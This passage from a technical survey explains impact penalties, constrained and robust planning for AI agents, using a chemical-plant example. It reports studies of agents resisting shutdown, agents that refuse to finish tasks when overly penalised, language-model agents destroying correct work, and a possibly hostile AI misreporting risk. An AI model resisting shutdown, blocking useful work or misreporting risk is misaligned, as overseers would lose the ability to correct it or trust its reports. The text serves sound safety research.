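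The off-switch example shows why AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes more able to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But penalizing every change can also hinder desirable ones, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. Some later designs penalize only harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes an action only if the agent predicts that its effect will be worse than that of doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weight times an action's harm rate, measured against a reference action such as the one a baseline policy would take. In medicine, this could steer the agent away from an operation that has good average results but a substantial risk of making some early-stage patients worse off.

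AUP can easily make an agent too cautious. In the goal-reaching tasks, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn auxiliary rewards. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore 1, and the agent's reward for success after the penalty is 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues found that an agent with λ above 1 never finished. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

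Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when inaction is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so a comparison with inaction does not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

Both impact penalties are meant to prevent harms missing from the reward. They offer much less protection against wrong beliefs, because the agent has to predict an impact before it can be penalised for it. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and the AUP agent that passed every test also planned with a perfect model. If the plant software has no model in which the valves are defective, it won't predict a burst valve, and the penalty on bold can be small.

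### Penalties on language-model agents

Impact measures have been hard to apply outside small test worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that they require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which an advanced agent in an open-ended setting cannot fully do. However, *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later version of AUP with a single auxiliary reward worked well in SafeLife, an environment more complicated than the simplest grids.

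Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models by replacing the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a number, such as a smaller language model. The penalty on an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The weight then changes after every step:

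λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the loss observed at that step, η is a step size and α is the target loss rate. A harmful step raises the weight and a harmless one lowers it. If the baseline action is always harmless and a large enough weight makes the agent choose it, the average loss after T steps is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight high enough to force the baseline action in every state. The guarantee doesn't require any assumption about how the situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

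Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which human annotators have marked unethical acts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each with its own ethical concern. These are the results for one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Agent | Violation rate | Reward |
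|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0.0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target reduced violations by about two-fifths with no visible loss of reward. Under the strictest target, the agent lost most of its reward advantage over an agent that always plays safe. Rewards varied a lot from run to run, so the smaller differences mean little. The method had a reliable fallback in this experiment because the researchers defined the baseline action as the one with the fewest violations.

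Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The formula shows why. With a starting weight of 0, a step size of 0.1 and a λ* of 1, the bound after 100 steps is 11 percentage points above the target. If each hot run in the plant had a 0.001 probability of bursting a valve, the first burst would take 1,000 hot runs on average, and the weight would fall after every harmless run until then.

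In a test with several teams of language-model agents, *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalized agents for granting favours that harmed an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same amount. Part of the extra safety therefore came from the agents helping less. Automatic feedback about errors caused by the agents' earlier changes instead appeared to help them keep granting favours in safer ways.

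### A worst case inside the reward

Relative reachability and AUP protect the agent's own future options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes of AUP. Those options may differ from what other people need. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead add the future welfare of others to the agent's reward. In their basic setting, the agent finishes its task and others then act in the world it leaves behind. The agent has a set of possible value functions V for these others, each with a probability. In the worst-case version, an agent that finishes in state s′ receives

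r + γ · c · min V(s′), taken over every V with a probability above zero.

This method combines a worst-case rule with a penalty. The minimum applies only to the effect on others, and the "caring coefficient" c sets how much that effect counts relative to the agent's own reward.

Suppose the plant's proxy reward counts only output, so bold earns 10, steady 4 and defer 1. The software considers two value functions for the neighbours. In the first, no action affects them. In the second, which has a probability of 0.001, bold reduces their value by 8 and steady reduces it by 1. With c and γ both equal to 1, the worst-case version scores bold at 2, steady at 3 and defer at 1, so the software picks steady. A version that averages over the value functions scores bold at 9.992, so the software picks bold and runs the reactor hot. The hybrid accounts for an improbable harm that is missing from the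 proxy reward, but only because someone included the second value function. Harsanyi's objection to maximin also applies to the hybrid, since a value function with a negligible probability can determine the minimum.

In one experiment, an agent had to play with a doll and leave it somewhere for the next agent. The version that averaged over the other agents' values left the doll close to most of them. The worst-case version placed it to minimize the distance for whoever was furthest away. A third version, which penalized only losses relative to the starting position, left the doll where it was because moving it would have harmed one of the agents.

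The main numerical results come from versions that average. Two agents each needed the only key to a factory. When c, the first agent's concern for the second, was below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key and got a reward of −24, while the second got −123. A slightly higher c made the first agent return the key, which lowered its own reward by 1 and raised the second agent's by 90. When c was above 1, the first agent let the second go ahead of it, and their total reward stayed the same.

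Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain a realistic set of value functions, and different people's values may not be on the same scale. The reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because it counts the agent's effect on others only at the end.

### Constrained planning

The standard formal model for constraints is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds one or more costs to the ordinary Markov decision process, each with a limit. With one cost c and a limit d, the agent solves

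maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

A limit on expected cost controls the average. Designers can also limit the probability that the total cost C exceeds some threshold, or limit the CVaR of the cost. For a disaster of a single fixed size, the three limits can amount to the same thing. In the plant, an expected cost of at most 0.5, a chance of at most 0.0005 that the cost exceeds 100, and a CVaR of at most 10 for the worst 5% of cases all exclude a loss of 1,000 once its probability is above 0.0005. They come apart for other costs:

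| Cost of an action | Expected cost (limit 0.5) | Chance of a cost above 100 (limit 0.0005) | CVaR, worst 5% (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with probability 0.001 | 1: excluded | 0.001: excluded | 20: excluded |
| 1,000 with probability 0.0001 | 0.1: allowed | 0.0001: allowed | 2: allowed |
| 10,000 with probability 0.0001 | 1: excluded | 0.0001: allowed | 20: excluded |
| 1 for certain | 1: excluded | 0: allowed | 1: allowed |

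A limit on the probability of harm does not depend on how bad the harm is, so it allows a disaster ten times as large if it is a tenth as likely. A limit on expected cost can exclude an action with small, routine costs. CVaR avoids both problems in this example.

All three limits rely on the agent's own estimate of the risk, which was also the weakness of the earlier cap of 0.0005. If the agent believes the hazard probability is 0.0001 but the true figure is 0.05, it satisfies all three by its own calculations and still causes a disaster in one hot run out of twenty.

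As with penalties, designers may be unable to specify every relevant constraint, which is partly why Turner and colleagues developed AUP. They also point out that much of safe reinforcement learning aims to avoid irrecoverable mistakes during training, and that an agent trained this way can still learn arbitrarily bad behaviour if its objective is wrong.

Designers also have to decide whether the task or the safety limit comes first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes an earlier method, by Saisubramanian and colleagues, that puts the task first and reduces side effects only within a "slack", the amount of task performance the agent may give up. With the harm measures of 6, 1 and 0, a slack of 5 would let the plant software move from bold to steady, which means giving up 4.991 in performance, but a slack of 4 would leave it running the reactor hot. The paper reverses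 this order, so the agent must satisfy the safety constraint first and can pursue its own objective only among the remaining actions, however much performance it loses.

### Adjusting the price until the limit holds

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit into a price. Let J_r(π) be the expected reward of policy π and J_c(π) its expected cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d).

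For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary penalty on cost, because the term λd is the same for every policy. The difference lies in who sets the weight. The designer chooses the limit d, and the algorithm searches for a suitable λ by alternating between two steps. It improves the policy at the current weight, then updates the weight to

max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − d)).

The weight rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. Overman and Bayati's update works much the same way but responds to each loss as it happens.

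In the plant example, adjusting the weight λ can go wrong by making the software switch back and forth between bold and steady. Suppose the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the limit is 0.0005, and the believed hazard probability is 0.001. Bold and steady then score equally when λ is 4,991. Below that weight, the software picks bold and breaks the limit, which pushes the weight up. Above it, the software picks steady and the weight falls again. As a result, it runs the reactor hot about half the time.

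A policy that tosses a fair coin between bold and steady satisfies the constraint. It has a 0.0005 chance of disaster and an expected reward of about 6.49, well above the 3.999 from steady. A cap on the whole policy can therefore allow the action the designers wanted to rule out. To exclude bold altogether, they have to cap the chance of disaster for each action separately.

Learning algorithms have similar trouble with oscillation. One remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second penalty proportional to the square of the violation. *CSPO* (2026) explains that this extra term takes effect shortly before the policy reaches the limit. Unlike a pure penalty, the augmented Lagrangian gives the exact solution to the constrained problem with a finite penalty weight, under suitable conditions. In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy, the method can still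 make the weight grow too fast and the policy oscillate, so users often have to tune it for each task.

A limit that must hold in every state is even harder to enforce, because each state needs its own weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to supply these weights and reports that the standard update makes training oscillate severely. Its method adds a squared penalty to steady training and outperformed earlier methods on both safety and reward in the paper's experiments.

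### Violations during training

Both a fixed penalty and a Lagrangian weight usually let the agent break the limit while it learns. Those violations matter if training takes place in the real world, and a Lagrangian method raises its weight in response to them. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm from 2017, with the first general guarantee of nearly satisfying the constraint at every update. The algorithm limits how far each update can overshoot the constraint but doesn't rule out overshooting. The survey adds that a Lagrangian weight can be hard to tune, and it cites baseline results from the Safety Gym benchmark that pointed to a need for stronger or better-tuned algorithms.

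With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess the weight. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two fixed penalties as baselines for its own method, one of 1 and one of 1,000 for each step outside the safe region. Adaptive penalties fall between a fixed weight and a full Lagrangian method. P3O, for example, strengthens its penalty when the total constraint cost is over its limit and weakens it when the cost is under the limit. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built from practical planning problems, tracks constraint violations throughout training for P3O and seven other algorithms.

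Another approach is to override the agent's decision when it is about to break the limit. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares such an override with a Lagrangian penalty in simulated control tasks, including balancing a pendulum and flying a quadrotor drone. The agent chose how long to wait between control updates, and longer waits were better as long as the system stayed safe. Both methods used the same check for danger one step ahead. The agents with the override never broke the limit. On the quadrotor, the Lagrangian agents broke it in up to 35.4% of cases when the researchers used the best version saved during training, and in 59.4% by the end of training. On the pendulum, the final rate averaged 43.5% with a standard deviation of 48.6 points, which suggests that agents from some training runs almost always broke the limit and others hardly ever did.

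Safety did not reduce performance here. On the three simpler tasks, the Lagrangian agents' average wait between updates was 21–52% shorter than that of agents with an override. *Learning When to Act* attributes this to the soft penalty, which forced them to hedge, whereas the override let the others commit to long waits. This is strong evidence for hard limits when a designer can write a reliable check. In the plant, a one-step check that relied on the benign model would be unreliable because it would let the software run the reactor hot.

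Designers can place similar limits on language-model agents without retraining them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage their own correct work while trying to fix a mistake they were falsely accused of making. The researchers added a gate that blocked deletions and other irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence for them or the user confirmed a second time. Across tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the gate reduced the rate of this over-correction from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written rule that required evidence but left every tool available reduced it to 13.2%. These agents were mistaken and had no reason to evade the rule, so the result doesn't show that a written rule would restrain an agent that wanted to do damage.

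### Limiting the discretion of an AI that may be misaligned

An agent working against its designers may misreport the risk of an action, which defeats any constraint that uses its estimates. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies constraints that don't depend on the AI being trustworthy. In the paper, a designer has to decide which patients receive a treatment that helps some and harms others. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group the treatment would help, but not which patients. The AI knows which patients it would help, but may be either aligned with the designer or trying to do as much harm as possible.

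The designer can fix the share of the group that receives treatment, leaving the AI to choose the patients, and can also limit the information the AI receives about each patient. Fudenberg and Liang score each arrangement by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, which is Hurwicz's rule. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its information is as useful as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and its information lets it do the most harm.

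Suppose the treatment would help 4/9 of a group and harm the rest, and the AI can identify perfectly who would benefit. If the designer requires it to treat exactly 4/9 of the group, an aligned AI treats everyone who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. A hostile AI treats only people who would be harmed, for a payoff of −4/9. Without this requirement, a hostile AI could treat everyone who would be harmed, for a payoff of −5/9. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when information is unrestricted, changing the share can only trade best-case gains for worst-case losses one for one. A designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case would get −1/9 from requiring a share of 4/9, and so would do better to have the AI treat nobody, for a payoff of 0.

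Limiting the AI's information improves the exchange rate. Suppose the designer gives it only information that can never push a patient's chance of benefiting below 1/3, though it can still identify some patients who are certain to benefit. The designer also reduces the treated share to 1/6. An aligned AI can then pick only patients who benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. A hostile AI can do no worse than treat patients with a 1/3 chance of benefiting, for a payoff of

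1/6 · (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18.

The best-case gain is now three times the worst-case loss. With the same weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the arrangement is worth 1/36, so it is better than not using the AI. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this choice is optimal for that weight.

The best restriction is generally one-sided. If treatment is unlikely to help a group, the designer should let the AI identify the patients who would clearly benefit, but may need to limit its ability to identify those who would clearly be harmed. The reverse holds for a group that treatment is likely to help. As designers become more cautious, they should first stop relying on the AI in groups where the usual decision is already clear, and do so last in groups where the chance of benefit is close to one half.

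The one-half threshold assumes that benefit and harm are equal in size. Fudenberg and Liang extend the model to unequal payoffs, which the plant example requires. There, running hot is the default only if the probability that the valves are sound exceeds 1003/1009, which matches the earlier cut-off of about 0.006 for the hazard probability. These limits don't depend on the AI's own estimate of the danger, but the designer must know how often the valves are sound across each group of plants and how much the information given to the AI could reveal about any one plant.

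## When a worst-case rule amounts to a penalty

A worst-case rule and a penalty can give an agent the same scores. In the plant, maximin scores bold at −1000, steady at 3 and defer at 1. In the benign model alone, they score 10, 4 and 1. If the designers give the software only the benign model but subtract 1010 from bold and 1 from steady, it gets the maximin scores and makes the same choice. The software can then choose without the hazardous model, though the designers need that model to calculate the two penalties.

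A worst-case rule also amounts to a penalty in much more general settings. One theorem covers agents that are unsure of their rewards, and an older formula covers agents unsure of their probabilities.

### Uncertain rewards

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, start from an agent that knows how the world responds to its actions but not exactly what each action is worth. It has an estimate r₀(a) for each action a. The true reward is r₀(a) + e(a), where the errors e can take any values in a set E. If the agent's policy picks action a with probability π(a), its lowest expected reward is

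min Σ π(a) · (r₀(a) + e(a)) = Σ π(a) · r₀(a) − max Σ −π(a) · e(a),

with the minimum and the maximum both taken over E. The estimates come out of the minimum because they don't depend on the errors. What remains is the ordinary expected reward minus a penalty.

Mathematicians have a name for the quantity in the penalty. The support function of E is

σ(y) = max Σ y(a) · e(a), taken over all e in E,

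and it measures how far the set extends in the direction y. The penalty is σ(−π). The set therefore fixes the penalty completely, and the designer has no separate weight to choose.

The theorem extends this to Markov decision processes with many steps if the agent knows the transition probabilities and the errors in one state don't limit the errors in another. The agent can then find a policy's worst-case value in the usual way, state by state, after subtracting each state's penalty from the expected reward in that state.

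Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and E contains all errors with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most 0.5. The penalty is then 0.5 · ‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of action probabilities. The scores are

always the first action: 1.0 − 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

an even mixture: 0.95 − 0.5 · 0.707 ≈ 0.596.

The best policy picks the first action with probability 4/7 and is worth 0.6. An agent that always takes the same action could lose the full 0.5. If the agent divides its choices between actions, an error of the same total size does less damage on average.

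This agent spreads probability across its actions, but that doesn't mean it avoids disasters. Every action's reward is equally uncertain under this set, so the agent never has a reason to make its highest-rated action less likely than another. With the plant's expected values of 8.990, 3.999 and 1, the software would run the reactor hot at least a third of the time, however large the radius, because a larger radius only brings it closer to choosing the three actions equally often.

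The agent behaves very differently if the set instead gives each action's error its own limit w(a), whatever the errors on the other actions. The penalty is then Σ π(a) · w(a), which penalises each action by a fixed w(a), and the agent has no reason to randomise. Limits of 1010 for bold, 1 for steady and 0 for defer reproduce the plant's maximin scores. The software avoids the hazard in this case because someone has set a much larger error limit for bold.

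### The adversary behind a common penalty

The theorem also works in reverse. Many learning algorithms already penalise a policy for departing from a reference policy, and researchers can ask which errors such a penalty guards against. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence. For two distributions q and p over outcomes x, it is

KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x)/p(x)).

It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

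Suppose an agent pays (1/β) · KL(π, π₀) for using policy π instead of the reference π₀. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this agent behaves as if an imagined adversary could reduce the reward for each action by an amount Δ(a), subject to

Σ π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)) ≤ 1.

The adversary can lower one reward only by raising another, because lowering them all would push the sum above 1.

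With the same rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, β equal to 10, and a reference that picks each action half the time, the best policy picks the first action about 73% of the time. The adversary's most damaging response lowers the first reward to 0.962 and raises the second to 0.962, which leaves the agent indifferent between the two actions. The agent's score after the penalty is also 0.962. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the policy's expected reward can't fall below this score for any rewards in the set.

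The set is small, though, because the condition on the adversary limits the reduction for any one action to (1/β) · ln(1/π₀(a)), which is 0.069 here. For the set to include a hidden loss of 1,010 on an action that the reference takes half the time, 1/β would have to exceed about 1,457. A policy can therefore be provably robust and still have no protection against a disaster outside the set. The guarantee is only useful if the real error lies in the set, and a designer who picks β for other reasons may never check whether it does.

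In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) derive the same penalty from a set of rewards that changes with the policy. They find the same worst-case rewards but warn that the larger set used by Brekelmans and colleagues may make an agent more conservative when it can solve the problem only approximately.

### A price on other models

The agent may instead be unsure of its probabilities. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, consider a decision-maker who has one approximating model, p, and fears that the data come from a distorted version of it, q. One way to limit the distortions is to put a price b on each nat of KL divergence. The agent then scores an action by

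min E_q[r] + b · KL(q, p), taken over all distributions q.

A high penalty for moving q away from p keeps q close to p, so the agent largely trusts its model, while a low penalty makes it cautious. An ordinary penalty weight has the opposite effect, since raising it makes the agent more cautious.

The minimum has a simple formula. Let Z = E_p[exp(−r/b)], and let q* be the distribution that gives each outcome x the probability p(x) · exp(−r(x)/b)/Z. Writing out the logarithms shows that

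E_q[r] + b · KL(q, p) = b · KL(q, q*) − b · ln Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and its lowest possible value is zero, when q equals q*. The score is therefore

−b · ln E_p[exp(−r/b)].

The worst-case model q* makes bad outcomes more probable and good ones less so, and the shift is exponential in the reward.

In the plant, with a hazard probability of 0.001, the results depend heavily on the price:

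| Price b | Hazard probability in the worst-case model for bold | Score of bold | Score of steady | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 1 | −931 | 3.999 | Steady |
| 100 | 0.961 | −313 | 3.999 | Steady |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 8.26 | 3.999 | Bold |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 8.94 | 3.999 | Bold |

The choice switches when the parameter is about 346. The scores approach those of maximin as the parameter approaches zero, and ordinary expected values as it grows without limit.

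The formula is also the certainty equivalent of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, with α = 1/b. An agent that trusts its model but dislikes risk therefore makes the same choices as one that is indifferent to risk but fears its model is wrong. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) traces this kind of risk-sensitive planning to Jacobson (1973), Whittle (1981), and Hansen and Sargent (1995).

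Economists call this rule multiplier preferences. It protects against underestimated hazards by exaggerating the dangers in the agent's model, but it cannot add a danger the model leaves out. If the software's model gives the hazard a probability of 0.0001, a penalty weight of 100 still scores bold at about −113, so the software picks steady. If the model gives the hazard no probability at all, every q that includes it is infinitely far from p, so bold scores 10 at any penalty weight.

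### A price or a boundary

Hansen and Sargent also study an agent that has a constraint instead of a penalty. It takes the worst case over every model whose KL divergence from p is at most c. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with those models as the set of priors. In the plant, setting c to about 0.0057 nats lets the hazard probability rise from 0.001 to about 0.006, where bold and steady tie. The software picks steady for any larger c.

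Both versions belong to a broader family called variational preferences, which *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools* (2016) credits to Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini. Each model q has its own cost, and the agent values an action at the minimum, across models, of expected utility plus that cost. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, treat penalties based on KL divergence as special cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the case where the cost is zero for models inside the set and infinite for models outside it. Restricting the set of models therefore amounts to an extreme penalty, applied to the models and not to the agent's actions.

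For a single action, Lagrange duality converts the boundary into a price. The lowest expected reward inside the boundary equals

max [−b · ln E_p[exp(−r/b)] − b · c], taken over all prices b of zero or more.

The penalty weight that achieves this maximum depends on the action. At a radius of 0.0057, it is about 565 for bold and 0.56 for steady, because steady's payoffs vary so little that only a very low weight would distort its probabilities as much. No single weight reproduces both boundary scores.

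If the agent can vary its actions smoothly, a single penalty weight can still lead it to the same choice as a worst-case rule. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) proves this for investors. An investor who assumes the worst case within a given KL radius holds the same portfolio as one who uses the matching KL penalty, as long as the radius is below a certain limit. Beyond that limit, the worst-case investor stops trading, while an investor who uses a penalty always holds something.

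A simple bet shows why. Suppose an investor can stake any amount x, gaining x with probability 0.51 and losing x otherwise. A constraint with a radius of just over 0.0002 nats allows models in which the chances are even or slightly worse, so an investor who uses it stakes nothing. An investor who uses a penalty with coefficient b stakes about 0.02b, which is $2 when b is 100. Very small stakes carry almost no risk, so a distortion of the model that incurs only a small penalty can't do enough harm to cancel the advantage. Unlike the penalty, the constraint makes an agent leave doubtful opportunities alone completely.

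The two versions can also differ in how they rank the options that the agent doesn't choose. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that they rank plans over time differently but are observationally equivalent, meaning that an observer who sees only the final choices can't tell which rule produced them.

### Penalties that depend on the plan

A designer usually could not set the penalties in these results by attaching numbers to actions in advance. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the agent prefers the mixture to either action alone. No ordinary reward can produce that preference, because the expected reward of a mixture always lies between the rewards of its parts. Derman and colleagues explain that the penalty changes the expected reward of the whole policy and cannot be moved into the reward function.

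When transitions are uncertain, the penalty that matches a worst-case rule depends on the value of the future, which depends on what the agent plans to do later. Suppose a running plant has a future value of 100, a closed plant has none, and the probability of closure may be up to 0.01 higher than estimated. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worst case lowers the agent's expected value by 0.99 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.99. If the running plant's future value is 1,000, the same uncertainty lowers the expected value by 9.9.

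Derman and colleagues prove that a matching penalty still exists. If the errors in the rewards and in the transition probabilities lie within Euclidean balls of radius α_r and α_P, the penalty in each state is

α_r · ‖π‖ + α_P · γ · ‖v‖ · ‖π‖,

where v lists the worst-case values of all the states. The agent has to update this penalty as it updates its values. It saves a great deal of computing time even so. In a test on a five-by-five grid, the ordinary worst-case calculation took 54.8 seconds to evaluate one policy, and the version with a penalty took 0.02 seconds to reach the same result.

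Derman and colleagues guarantee that this faster planning converges, but only for small errors in the transitions. With 25 states and a discount factor of 0.99, one of their conditions alone requires α_P to be below about 0.002. Their ball also includes changes that make the probabilities no longer add up to 1. As a result, the penalty applies even when all the next states are equally good and a wrong transition would do no harm.

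The KL version has the same dependence on the future. In many-step problems, the agent applies the formula at each step to the value of the next state s′:

V(s) = max {r(s, a) − γ · b · ln E_p[exp(−V(s′)/b)]}, taken over all actions a.

*Dynamic Programming* gives an equation of this form for risk-sensitive agents. The implied penalty is the difference between the value it produces and the value an ordinary agent would calculate, and it changes whenever V does.

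### Caution that no reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that it is often impossible to make an ordinary agent behave cautiously by choosing a Markov reward function. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and an agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards.

Their theorem applies to two such rewards, R₁ and R₂, with the same discount factor of at least 0.5. If both rank every infinite sequence of states and actions in the same order, then the return under R₁ is a positive multiple of the return under R₂, plus a constant. A concave utility function keeps the order of the returns but doesn't have this form. So no Markov reward can give an ordinary maximiser constant absolute risk aversion about its total return, except in the trivial case where every policy is equally good.

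For example, an agent might stay in one state and earn 0 or 1 at each of two steps, with no discounting. Under a concave utility, a second success must add less than the first, but a Markov reward adds the same amount for both because it can't depend on what the agent has already earned.

The theorem has an important exception because it requires the rewards to agree on every conceivable sequence, including those the environment makes impossible. If each state can be reached by only one path, the state records the agent's history, and the designer can write a reward for any transformation of the return. The plant example meets this condition because it has only one decision. Skalse and Abate reply that such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and would produce different behaviour in another one.

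They also show that no Markov reward ranks policies as maximin over several rewards does, unless one of those rewards is the lowest for every policy. The original plant meets this condition because no action does better in a hazardous plant than in a benign one, which is why fixed penalties of 1010 and 1 were enough.

The condition fails if the software can also shut down and inspect, which is worth 0 in a benign plant and 8 in a hazardous one. The worst value is 3 for steady and 0 for inspecting. A policy that picks steady with probability 8/9 and inspects otherwise is worth about 3.56 in either plant, so maximin ranks this mixture above both of its parts, which an ordinary reward cannot do.

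Whether a reward can express a goal depends on the standard used. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. A weaker standard requires only that one particular policy be optimal, and some Markov reward always achieves this if the policy picks a definite action in each state. But the designer would need to know the cautious policy beforehand. The stricter standard also matters in practice because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

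Impact penalties have a related limit. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation score an action by what the agent could still do afterwards. Skalse and Abate call goals of this kind modal, and they prove that an ordinary reward can reproduce a modal goal in any one known environment. If the goal actually depends on what is possible, however, no single reward can reproduce it in all environments. The designer has to recalculate the penalty for each new environment or build an agent that can recalculate it.

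An agent can still pursue such goals. Specialised algorithms exist for many of them, including the Lagrangian methods for constraints. The results rule out only the simplest approach, in which the designer adjusts the reward and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged.

### Who knows about the harm, and when

The two methods can give the same scores, but they differ in who has to work out the harm and when. With a worst-case rule, designers describe what might be wrong with the agent's model, and the agent works out while planning how much harm each possible error would do. With a fixed penalty, the designers have to work out the harm before the agent starts. In the plant this took one subtraction, but in a large environment they would need to solve most of the agent's planning problem to find the right figures.

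A fixed penalty weight also doesn't adjust as the evidence changes. The economist Kasa sets the limit on KL divergence so that agents guard only against models that could plausibly have produced the data they have seen. Suppose the software has records of n similar plants, and they continue to support its estimate of 0.001. If a rival model q were true, the evidence for q over p would average n · KL(q, p) nats. If the software guards against every rival for which this average is at most 3 nats, or odds of about 20 to 1, its limit is 3/n. Like the agent that relied on valve inspections, it picks steady after 100 records and bold after 1,000.

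An agent with a fixed penalty weight of 100 would pick steady even after a million such records, and one with a fixed weight of 1,000 would pick bold after ten. The designers could raise the weight as the records accumulate, but they would then be calculating the size of the set indirectly.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, address a similar problem in agents whose observations are deliberately corrupted. They show that existing penalty methods correspond to a constrained problem with a fixed multiplier, and they adjust the multiplier during training instead. Designers can also base the size of a penalty on how much several learned reward models disagree, so that it reflects what those models have and haven't learned.

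Ordinary penalties have an advantage where designers cannot describe the possible errors. An impact penalty, for instance, can discourage an agent from breaking a vase even if the designers have no reward function that values the vase. A worst-case rule could match this if its set of reward functions included one for every condition the agent might disturb. The designers would then have to decide how much each condition could be worth, which is the same judgement they make when choosing a penalty weight.

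## Worst-case planning over many steps

What happens in a chemical plant on one day limits what its operators can do the next. A worst-case rule for an agent running the plant has to account for how each outcome affects everything that follows, including the agent's later choices.

The standard model for worst-case planning over many steps is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has one probability distribution over the next state for each state s and action a. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) replaced that single distribution with a set of distributions P(s, a). He proved that the main results of ordinary planning still hold if the sets have a property called rectangularity. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently studied the same problem, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits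 them and Iyengar with the first efficient methods for solving it.

### The worst-case Bellman equation

An ordinary agent can plan with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. The robust version adds a minimum:

V(s) = max {r(s, a) + γ · min E_p[V(s′)]},

where the maximum is over actions a and the minimum is over distributions p in P(s, a). An agent can solve the equation by starting with any guess for the values and applying the right-hand side over and over until they settle.

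Suppose the plant earns 10 a day when it runs hot and 4 a day at the usual temperature. A burst valve closes it for good, which ends all rewards. Running steady never bursts a valve, while each hot day does so with a probability q between 0 and 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted rewards are

always steady: 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400

always hot: 10/(1 − 0.99 · (1 − q)).

Running hot is worth 1,000 if q is 0 and about 336 if q is 0.02, so the worst-case agent runs steady. An expected-value maximiser that puts q at 0.001 expects about 910 from running hot, so it runs hot. The worst-case agent would also run hot if the upper end of the range were below about 0.015.

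More pessimism does not always make an agent more careful. Suppose the designers know so little that they treat every next state as possible after either action. In the worst case, the plant then closes after one day whatever the agent does, so running hot is worth 10 and running steady is worth 4. The agent therefore runs hot, since it assumes that running steady would not keep the plant open.

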